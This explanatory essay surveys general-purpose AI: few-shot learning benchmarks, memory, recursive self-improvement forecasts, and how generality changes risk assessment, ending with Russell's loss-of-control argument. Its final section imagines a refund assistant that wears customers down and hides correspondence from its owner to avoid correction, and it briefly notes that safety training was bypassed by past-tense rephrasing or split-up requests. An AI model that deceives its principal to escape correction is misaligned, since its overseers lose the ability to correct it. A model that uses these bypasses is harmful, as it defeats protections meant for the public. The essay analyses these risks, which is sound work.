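Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence introduced a test of learning from few examples, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule changes them. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. The higher score required no more examples, so o3 learned quickly in the sense of needing few examples, but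 not in the sense of needing little computation.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls and the goal, and the scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. This is close to a direct test of Russell's definition, because it compares how models and people learn an unfamiliar task.

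Language models have also started to learn physical tasks from very little practice. In Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, models control the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked by cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. Each model gets up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it can use what happened in earlier attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9%, 10% and 45% on its three attempts.

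GPT-6 Astra completed a driving course of about 135 metres on its second attempt, which would be a good result for a human learner. However, it took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of 1.5 kilometres per hour, which is far below a useful driving speed. The two attempts cost about $10 in total.

GPT-6 Astra has also learned a task from a single demonstration, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave the model the video. It then controlled a robot arm to do the task in the same way, and succeeded on the first attempt. One success is weak evidence of a dependable skill, however. The article also reports repeated trials of other tasks, in which the model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

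All these systems need far less practice than OpenAI Five needed to learn Dota 2. They also start with far more knowledge, so researchers disagree about how much of their performance to attribute to learning from that practice.

### Does learning count as quick after so much pretraining?

How quickly GPT-6 Astra learned the course depends on whether its earlier training is counted. It took two attempts in the Toyota, but it had already learned from trillions of words. Counting those words would make it one of the slowest learners ever built.

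Human learning offers a good argument for the first view. A 17-year-old who passes a driving test after 40 hours of lessons has also spent 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but people don't usually count those years as time spent learning to drive. Pretraining also happens once and serves every later task, so the amount of pretraining per task shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Russell's definition supports this view as well, since it doesn't count prior knowledge against a system.

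The objection is that pretraining may help only with tasks that resemble something in the training data. Written sources contain plenty about melodies and sums, but much less about how hard to grip a wet plate. That would fit the robot results, where five practice episodes were enough for the abacus but did not help with the laundry. The results could have other explanations, since cloth is hard for any robot to handle. But if the objection is right, models will learn much more slowly as tasks become less familiar, whereas Russell's definition requires them to learn quickly in "any" task environment.

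Tests could settle this disagreement. Researchers could give models and people a series of tasks that are less and less like anything in the models' training data, and compare how much practice each needs at each step. Keeping the tasks unfamiliar is hard. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release because models reach the top scores, and that test material from widely used benchmarks has leaked into training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason.

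Current evidence suggests that in-context learning is quick where it works, but the evidence that it works for any human task is much weaker.

### Keeping what they learn

An AI system that learns a task quickly but soon forgets it isn't much use. Developers can work around this without changing the model's parameters by keeping a long record of past work in the model's input, letting the model search a database, or having it write notes for later use.

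Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and database search "capability contortions" because both use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. They argue that long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that would keep adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

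DeepMind's framework implies a more generous view. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they care more about what it can accomplish than how. They acknowledge that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

For safety and for business, the generous view is more useful, because the whole system is what acts in the world. People rely on notes and manuals too. The humanoid test gives some idea of how much skill notes can hold. After practice, each model kept only the files it had written, including notes and code, and began every scored episode from a fresh copy of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes show that these files can be enough for tasks such as playing the toy piano.

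These systems depend on a record of their own actions. In the test that Wallstreetcn describes, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts when it had this record, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed movement.

Some skills are also hard to write down. The furniture importer's assistant can easily record that the owner never refunds scratched tables without a photograph, but it would struggle to record everything an experienced clerk has learned about which complaints are likely to be false. Notes get longer as experience accumulates, and the assistant has to find the right one each time.

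### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues answered yes. They argued that it is unreasonable to demand that machines be free of errors or expert in every field, because people count as intelligent without being either.

That is a sound reply to anyone who cites a single silly mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent, but it is less effective against the case Hendrycks and colleagues had made a few months earlier. They don't require perfection or universal expertise, and GPT-5 still got only 57 points because it lacked abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. A person who had lost that ability would need constant help to hold down most jobs.

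Chen and colleagues could answer, correctly, that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. But a system can count as intelligent largely because of what it can do now, and its ability to take over any human job also depends on what it can learn and retain. A model could therefore satisfy Chen and colleagues and still fail Russell's definition, so their conclusion, even if right, wouldn't mean that general-purpose AI in the strong sense has arrived.

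### The breakthroughs Russell thought were missing

In his 2022 essay, Russell named three areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs before general-purpose AI could arrive: understanding language, making decisions over long timescales, and using knowledge cumulatively in learning. Progress since then has been very uneven.

Language ability has changed the most. Russell described the models of the time as brittle and often parrot-like. Three years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, including careful proofreading and questions about long documents. It still got no marks for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

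Models have also become far better at long tasks, with time horizons rising from about one hour to 27 hours. They can now plan and carry out work that would take a programmer several days. There is much less evidence that they can make good decisions over months, particularly when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right, as in choosing a research direction.

AI has made the least progress in using knowledge cumulatively. A person who learns one job uses that knowledge to learn the next, and remembers how to do both. Current models can build on their own notes, but what they learn while working doesn't normally become part of the model until a developer trains it again.

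Russell also expected the field to move from relying on deep learning alone to building systems from separate parts based on logic and probability, with deep learning in a supporting role. So far, the opposite has happened in robotics, where two language models now rank above every system designed for robot control on Playground. His doubt that more data and computing would be enough by themselves is better supported. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and developers have not yet found an equally good method for work without such answers.

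## Why expect such systems to exceed human ability?

There are two main arguments that general-purpose AI in the strong sense would exceed human ability. One is that computers have large advantages over brains in speed, memory and ease of copying, so a machine that matched people at every job would already be far better than them at many. The other is that AI research is a human job, so a machine that could do it could help build a better machine. Neither argument shows when this would happen, and the pace of improvement in the second depends on how quickly research gets harder.

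### Human ability is not a physical limit

Russell asks what evidence there could be "that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain". It is hard to think of any, and chess programs passed the best human players long ago.

This step is sound, but it shows only that machines more capable than people are possible, not that anyone will manage to build them. The rest of the argument depends on how computers differ from brains.

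### Hardware and copying

Russell mentions speed, memory and input bandwidth, or how fast a system can take in information. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, gives a longer list. Language models can already take in several books within seconds, and engineers can make them run faster by adding computing power. Unlike a person, who keeps the same brain for life, an AI system can also move to a better computer.

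The most important difference is probably that an AI system can be copied. If the furniture importer needs a second clerk, he has to spend another two weeks training one, and the first clerk can pass on only what she can explain. Once an AI assistant has learned the job, he can copy it in minutes, along with all its notes. If one copy finds that one supplier's wardrobes arrive with cracked hinges, every other copy can use that fact at once. Developers can also average the parameter adjustments from many copies, so each copy learns from the experience of all of them.

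These advantages grow as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together these multiply to about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would be a factor of 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion copies of a system for each one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so they also consider a case where it stays flat. Costs would then fall about fourfold a year, and computing that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

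Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. Genewein and colleagues point out that a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn from. They also discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence that humans form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can communicate only a little of what they think. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never need such ideas, and so might not develop them.

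A more basic problem is that quantity doesn't guarantee quality. A thousand average chess players would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen. Extra copies help most when people can divide the work or recognise a good answer, as with a thousand attempts at a proof. The hardware argument therefore gives good reason to expect general-purpose AI to produce far more work than people can, but less reason to expect it to have better ideas.

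### No single moment of overtaking

A system meets Russell's definition only when its weakest relevant ability reaches a good human standard, and by then its other abilities will have improved too. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic many decades ago and at chess in the 1990s, but they still can't reliably load a washing machine. When they can, they will still be better than people at arithmetic.

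Russell therefore expects no single moment when AI overtakes humans. He argues that by the time a system is general across all branches of thought, it will almost certainly be so far ahead of humans in many of them that a direct comparison will be meaningless. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. They define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks.

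Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than outperforming humans at many tasks. A superintelligent system would have to do better at virtually every kind of task than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

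### Mathematics as a test of the human ceiling

A plausible reason to expect AI to stall at the human level is that language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator would be no better than the people it imitates. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this idea because their answers aren't in anything people have written.

AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite within a finite time. They also cite a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

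The largest batch came from OpenAI on October 6. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the papers contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians had not solved any of these problems.

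These results are strong evidence that AI systems are not generally limited to human ability. Reinforcement learning probably explains them, because it can reward a model for a correct proof even if no person would have written one like it. Some of the problems may have been open mainly because few people had worked on them, but that is unlikely to be true of Navier–Stokes.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Models did much worse on METR's tasks that depend on judgement. AI may therefore take longer to exceed human ability in management, politics or teaching, where good feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

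### AI research as a human job

The second argument dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing predicted in a Manchester lecture that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

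Good's argument started with a machine already far more capable than people. A system that met Russell's definition would be enough for the argument, because teams of humans can do AI research well and the system could by definition learn to do it too. Its owner could then run thousands of copies.

AI research might even be automated before general-purpose AI in the strong sense exists. Much of the work is programming, mathematics and computer experiments, which are among the things models do best, so a system could design its successor without being able to do physical chores such as laundry. It could, for example, produce better training data, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening already. i-SCOOP, in a summary of their paper, also lists designing faster and more efficient chips.

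### When improvement speeds itself up

Better AI makes research faster, but research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Good's explosion requires the first effect to outweigh the second. In an essay on Good's argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", or how much new ability a system gains by putting its existing ability back into research.

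A simple model shows what has to be true. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that whenever its ability doubles, research goes twice as fast. Suppose also that each doubling takes *d* times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes *d*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the results are:

| Value of *d* | First doubling | Second | Third | Total for five doublings |
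|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months | About 3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | About 13 years |

Feedback makes progress speed up by itself only if *d* is less than 2. If *d* is exactly 2, growth is steady and exponential, and if it is more than 2, progress slows down.

When *d* is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that they never add up to more than 48 months. Taken literally, the model implies infinite ability within four years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI in 1985. They add that in nature, such growth normally runs into limits long before it becomes infinite and flattens into an S-shaped curve. Automation of AI research has only begun, so nobody knows where those limits are.

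Nobody knows the value of *d* for AI research either. But even if it is 3, AI keeps improving and could still surpass human ability, because the feedback condition determines only whether there is an explosion.

### Bottlenecks

The model's least realistic assumption is that AI speeds up every part of research. Even a fully automated researcher has to wait for experiments to finish, and pretraining a large model takes weeks or months.

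Suppose AI can do 90 days' worth of a 100-day research project 100 times faster, but can't speed up the other 10 days. The AI's part now takes 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A much larger gain requires shrinking the part that AI can't speed up. If that part were only 1 of the 100 days, the project would be about 50 times faster.

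To add this bottleneck to the growth model, we can keep *d* at 1.5 but let AI's growing ability speed up only 90% of the work. The first six doublings then take about 12, 9.9, 8.8, 8.6, 9.5 and 11.7 months. Progress speeds up for about three years and then slows, as in a small version of the S-shaped curve, because each doubling takes more work than the last and the 10% that AI can't speed up eventually takes most of the time.

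Bottlenecks are a good argument against unlimited growth within months, but a much weaker one against fast growth in general. Research that went nine times faster would still fit a decade of progress into about 13 months. The size of the bottleneck can also change. AI researchers might learn to get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments. But once ideas and code are easy to produce, researchers will want to run many more experiments and may run short of computing power.

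### What the laboratories report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

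Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true. If writing code were 20% of the work and AI made it five times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 1.2 times faster. Google would struggle to tell a gain of that size from the effects of hiring more people or buying more chips.

A few weeks later, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview published on November 29 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, a much faster pace than before.

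The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which is close to the automation of some components described in Google's report. Four releases in five weeks don't show that the underlying technology improved faster, since the models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. Google's formal assessment is better evidence of the size of the effect than an interview about a successful run of products. But it describes the situation in October, and the lab may have sped up since.

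Outside measurements don't settle whether AI progress keeps accelerating. On Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. This looks like a single increase in pace rather than continuing acceleration. However, the index's units are arbitrary, so a steady rise in score could hide growing gains in practical usefulness.

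Many people inside the companies expect more. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement reprinted by Clark that includes the sentence "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." Investors are betting on the same outcome. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. These people know the technology well, but their signatures and investments are evidence of what they expect, not of how AI has already affected the pace of research.

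### Whether and when

People have wrongly predicted when such systems would arrive for as long as they have argued that they would. According to SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1977, John McCarthy, another pioneer of the field, more cautiously guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. Russell still agreed with that range in 2022 and thought that general-purpose AI was not close.

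Good's argument doesn't depend on a date, so his missed forecast doesn't refute it. Someone could accept every step of the case for superhuman AI and still expect it to take a century. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" mostly dispute how fast it will change society.

Forecast dates for AGI have become much earlier in recent years. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. The median forecast in a survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues are wary of all these numbers, partly because the field has no record of settled AGI forecasts to show who predicts well. The wording of a question alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

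Some recent forecasts give much earlier dates. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Before that, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

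Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This bears directly on the feedback loop, but one estimate from one company is weak evidence for such a large change, and Google's finding a month earlier points the other way. It also matters whether the estimate measures employees' productivity or the speed of research, because employees could become several times more productive without research going several times faster if they spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

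Sarma and colleagues consider faster AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They want AI companies to measure the speed-up in a standard way, because outsiders have to infer it from indirect signals.

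## What does generality change in the analysis of risk?

A general-purpose model can be riskier than a set of narrow tools even if it does nothing better than a competent person. Engineers usually assess a product by listing what it will do, testing it on those tasks and estimating how much harm a failure would cause. Breadth and adaptability undermine every step, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will do, users can extend its abilities after the tests, and many of its useful abilities can also be used for harm. A fault in one model can also affect many products at once, and one system can carry out a plan that used to require several tools and a person to connect them.

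### What the international safety report covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses breadth to decide which systems to cover, but not which risks. It covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition follows the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. It adds that scientific understanding is weakest there, so policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

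The report sorts these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning the effects of widespread use on things like employment. It says they are hard to manage partly because the technology is complex, develops quickly and is used across many sectors. Only the use across many sectors follows directly from generality. A narrow neural network can be just as hard to interpret, so not everything in the report is evidence about generality.

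### Tests can't cover an open-ended list of tasks

Suppose the furniture importer buys a program that only sorts refund claims into "pay" and "refuse". He can draw 3,000 past claims at random and compare its answers with his own. If it makes no mistakes, he can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, because a program with a 0.1% error rate would make no mistakes on 3,000 random claims only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

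The calculation works only if future claims resemble the past ones. A general assistant will also get requests that have nothing to do with refunds. A customer might ask it whether a varnish is safe for a baby's cot, and an employee might ask it to draft a dismissal letter. Another 3,000 refund claims would make the estimate for refunds more precise but would barely help predict how the assistant would answer the question about varnish.

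Average error rates also matter less when someone is looking for the errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A tester who tried only the present tense would have missed this.

Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". High test scores often overstate how useful a system is, and the same tests can miss harmful behaviour. In one study the report describes, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

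Some of this gap has nothing to do with generality. Leaked test questions and multiple-choice formats that let models take shortcuts would also mislead someone testing a narrow model. Better tests could fix both problems, but no test can sample uses that nobody has thought of yet.

The importer can regain some certainty by blocking every request that isn't about a return, which again gives him a fairly stable set of cases to sample. This makes his product easier to test but doesn't help the model's developer, whose other customers use the model for other things.

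### Abilities can change after release

A chess program on a faster computer plays better chess, but it still only plays chess. People can extend a general-purpose model to new kinds of task by changing its prompt, fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or letting it work for longer. Some of these changes take little effort. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step.

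*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the extra software that makes it an agent. It tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on 139 questions that required web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when runs spoiled by a software fault were left out, and 14 points higher when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, so its structure may not explain the whole difference. This hardly matters for risk analysis, because users can add tools as well.

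More elaborate software doesn't always help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that hand-designed additions, such as teams of cooperating workers, brought little gain and often made results worse for capable models doing machine-learning engineering. It suggests this is because developers now train models inside a simple coding loop, where the models learn much of what the extra software used to supply. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on scaffolding in general, but on his harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from it.

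Another way to get more out of a released model is to pay for more computing. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by raising the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains for six models:

| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
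|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The models could also submit many answers, and in half of the runs the researchers told them whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained about 15 points with this feedback and 8 without it. People who use a model for research won't usually have anyone to mark its answers, so the lower figure is probably a better guide for them. An attacker does get feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

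The effect is larger for long cyber-security tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI reports that the longest task in that set takes people 12 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The price per token also tends to fall, so a model can become more dangerous in the years after its release without anyone changing it.

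It is debatable whether a model gains an ability in these cases or had it all along. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour it can already produce from training that makes new behaviour possible. A cyberattack does the same harm either way, but the distinction matters to testers. They could have found an existing ability before release with more effort, though they can't find one that a customer creates later.

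Testing the model and the added software separately doesn't show how they will behave together. In a small experiment in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same added software, called scaffolds, produced quite different behaviour in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout. A tester would therefore have to examine each combination, but developers can't examine combinations that their customers haven't built yet. If a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't recall the model after someone finds a dangerous combination.

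### The same ability serves good and harmful ends

Security engineers need to find a program's flaws to repair them, and attackers need to find the same flaws to exploit them, so an AI agent that can find them helps whichever side uses it first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Fixed-purpose tools can be dangerous too, including some that biologists use, though their makers can often prevent misuse by leaving a function out. The importer's refund program can't help a burglar because it only sorts claims. But removing a general-purpose model's ability to find software flaws would probably make it much worse at programming. The developer's alternative is to judge each request, often without knowing, for example, whether a request to find a program's weaknesses comes from its owner or a thief.

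Safeguards that judge requests sometimes refuse legitimate ones and allow harmful ones. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad. The statement responded to a government order that Anthropic believed had been prompted by a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it illustrates how a safeguard can be too strict for honest customers and still too weak for a government.

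Harmful knowledge is sometimes easier to separate. Research cited in the 2026 safety report found that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. Filtering should work best for specialised knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. It is less promising against fraud, because writing a persuasive email takes much the same skill whether the email is honest or false.

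### Many products can fail together

Suppose that 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If each runs on its own model and the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Now suppose that they all run on one model, which is the only part that can fail. There is a 1% chance of 100 failures, so the expected number is again 0.01 × 100 = 1. The averages are identical, but the possible outcomes are very different:

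| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

Real products have other parts that can fail. But even if the shared model accounts for only a tenth of each product's risk, all 100 have a 0.1% chance of failing together each year.

If the harm from each failure adds up, the shared model is no worse on average than separate models would be. It is worse when the products serve as backups for each other, or when recovery depends on something scarce. For example, the importer can hire temporary staff for a week if only his assistant breaks down, but there won't be enough temporary staff for everyone if every retailer's assistant breaks down in the same week.

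Sharing a model also has a safety advantage. The developer of a model used in 100 products can afford far more testing than 100 small developers could, and one repair fixes all 100 products. If better testing cut the model's yearly chance of failure to 0.2%, the expected number of product failures per year would fall from 1 to 0.2. The chance of losing all 100 at once would still be 0.2%, far higher than with independent models. In this example, the shared model is therefore better for reducing average harm, but someone mainly worried about a catastrophe might still prefer independent models.

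A government order can make a model unavailable to all its users at once, even if the model has no technical fault. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those.

Shared errors can be harder to notice than a shutdown. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. Suppose 100 employers use the same model to screen job applications. If it wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses all 100 chances, although no single employer sees anything unusual. If the employers screened independently, another might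 still hire her.

Using different models gives less protection than the table suggests, because their failures aren't independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. Combining five of these programs by majority vote brought less than half the expected gain in reliability. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A market with 100 different models therefore lies somewhere between the two columns of the table, and may be moving towards the second.

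### One system can carry out a whole plan

To steal data from a company, an attacker might have to survey its network, obtain a password, move from one computer to another and find the valuable files. Fixed-purpose tools can help with most of these steps, but a skilled person has to choose the tools, interpret the results and decide what to do next. The shortage of such people limits the number of attacks. A general-purpose agent can do their work too, so an analyst who assesses its help with each step separately will underestimate how much it helps the attacker overall.

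AISI tests this with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found that, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run reached 22 steps. A few months later, as McFadyen and colleagues note, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both this attack and a shorter one on an industrial control system, though it didn't succeed on every attempt.

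Progress on whole plans can be abrupt, perhaps because small gains in reliability at each step compound. If a system succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't try again, it completes all 32 steps only about 3% of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 99% per step, it completes them about 72% of the time, though a test of any single step would show an improvement of only nine percentage points. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes them more likely to complete the plan than this calculation implies.

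Safeguards that check each request separately have a similar weakness. A model might refuse to attack a company but complete each small task that the attack requires. The 2026 safety report confirms that users can sometimes get harmful results by splitting up their requests.

This part of the argument doesn't apply to every general-purpose model. An image generator is general-purpose in the weak sense, but it can't carry out a burglary or a fraud from start to finish. Plans that need physical work still depend on people because current models handle objects poorly. An agent that replaces the people who connected the steps also removes people who could have noticed a problem and stopped, which is relevant to loss of control. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure involving AI agents could spread across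 organisations and borders.

### Computers and electricity are general-purpose too

A sceptic could point out that electricity also has countless uses, good and bad, and that nobody expects a power company to test them all. The comparison works well for two of the problems above, harmful uses and shared failures. A burglar's drill runs on the same current as a carpenter's, and a power cut stops every machine on the grid. Societies therefore have long experience of managing both problems.

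The comparison is weaker when we ask who has to adapt the technology to a new task. An engineer has to design an electrical machine for each job, and an inspector can then test that machine. Computers are more flexible, but for most of their history somebody had to write a program for each new task. That took time and skill, and each program had a limited function that people could examine before they used it.

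General-purpose AI removes much of this work. Its developers train it on data instead of writing instructions for each task, and users can often give an agent its goal in ordinary language. The importer can describe his refund rules and have a working assistant within a minute. In effect, he has created a new product that no engineer designed and no inspector has seen. Safety rules based on a product's intended purpose are hard to apply here because the user often decides the purpose after the sale.

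This is a difference of degree. Spreadsheets have let people without programming skills build their own tools for decades, and some of those tools have contained expensive mistakes. Many companies still need engineers to connect a model to their databases, and Starace's results show that this work can greatly affect what the model achieves. Kriuk distinguishes coverage from autonomy of adaptation. A model that covers many tasks but needs an engineer for each new one is still fairly similar to a computer, though less so as models do more of the adapting themselves.

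## What does exceeding human ability add to the risk?

A general-purpose system can do harm through misuse or shared failures even if it is no more capable than a person. If it is much more capable, people may also lose control of it, because it could pursue a mistaken goal too effectively for them to stop it. Another danger is that if machines do every job better than people, nobody will have a practical reason to keep people involved, even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

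### Russell's argument about control

In his 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell tries to explain how that could happen without the machines becoming conscious or malicious. His argument has three premises:

1. Developers build AI systems to pursue fixed objectives that people give them. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI.
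2. People can't specify everything they care about completely and correctly.
3. A more capable machine does more harm by pursuing a faulty objective. It also has a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it achieving that objective.

He concludes that if developers keep to the standard model, a future in which machines take control is almost inevitable.

Suppose the furniture importer tells his assistant to spend as little as possible on refunds. He also wants to treat customers honestly but doesn't think to say so. A weak assistant wrongly refuses a few claims, customers complain, and he corrects it. A stronger one learns which customers give up when it asks for a third photograph, so spending falls and he hears no complaints. An even stronger one might predict that if he read the correspondence, he would change the instruction and spending would rise. Keeping the correspondence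 from him would then serve its objective of spending less on refunds.

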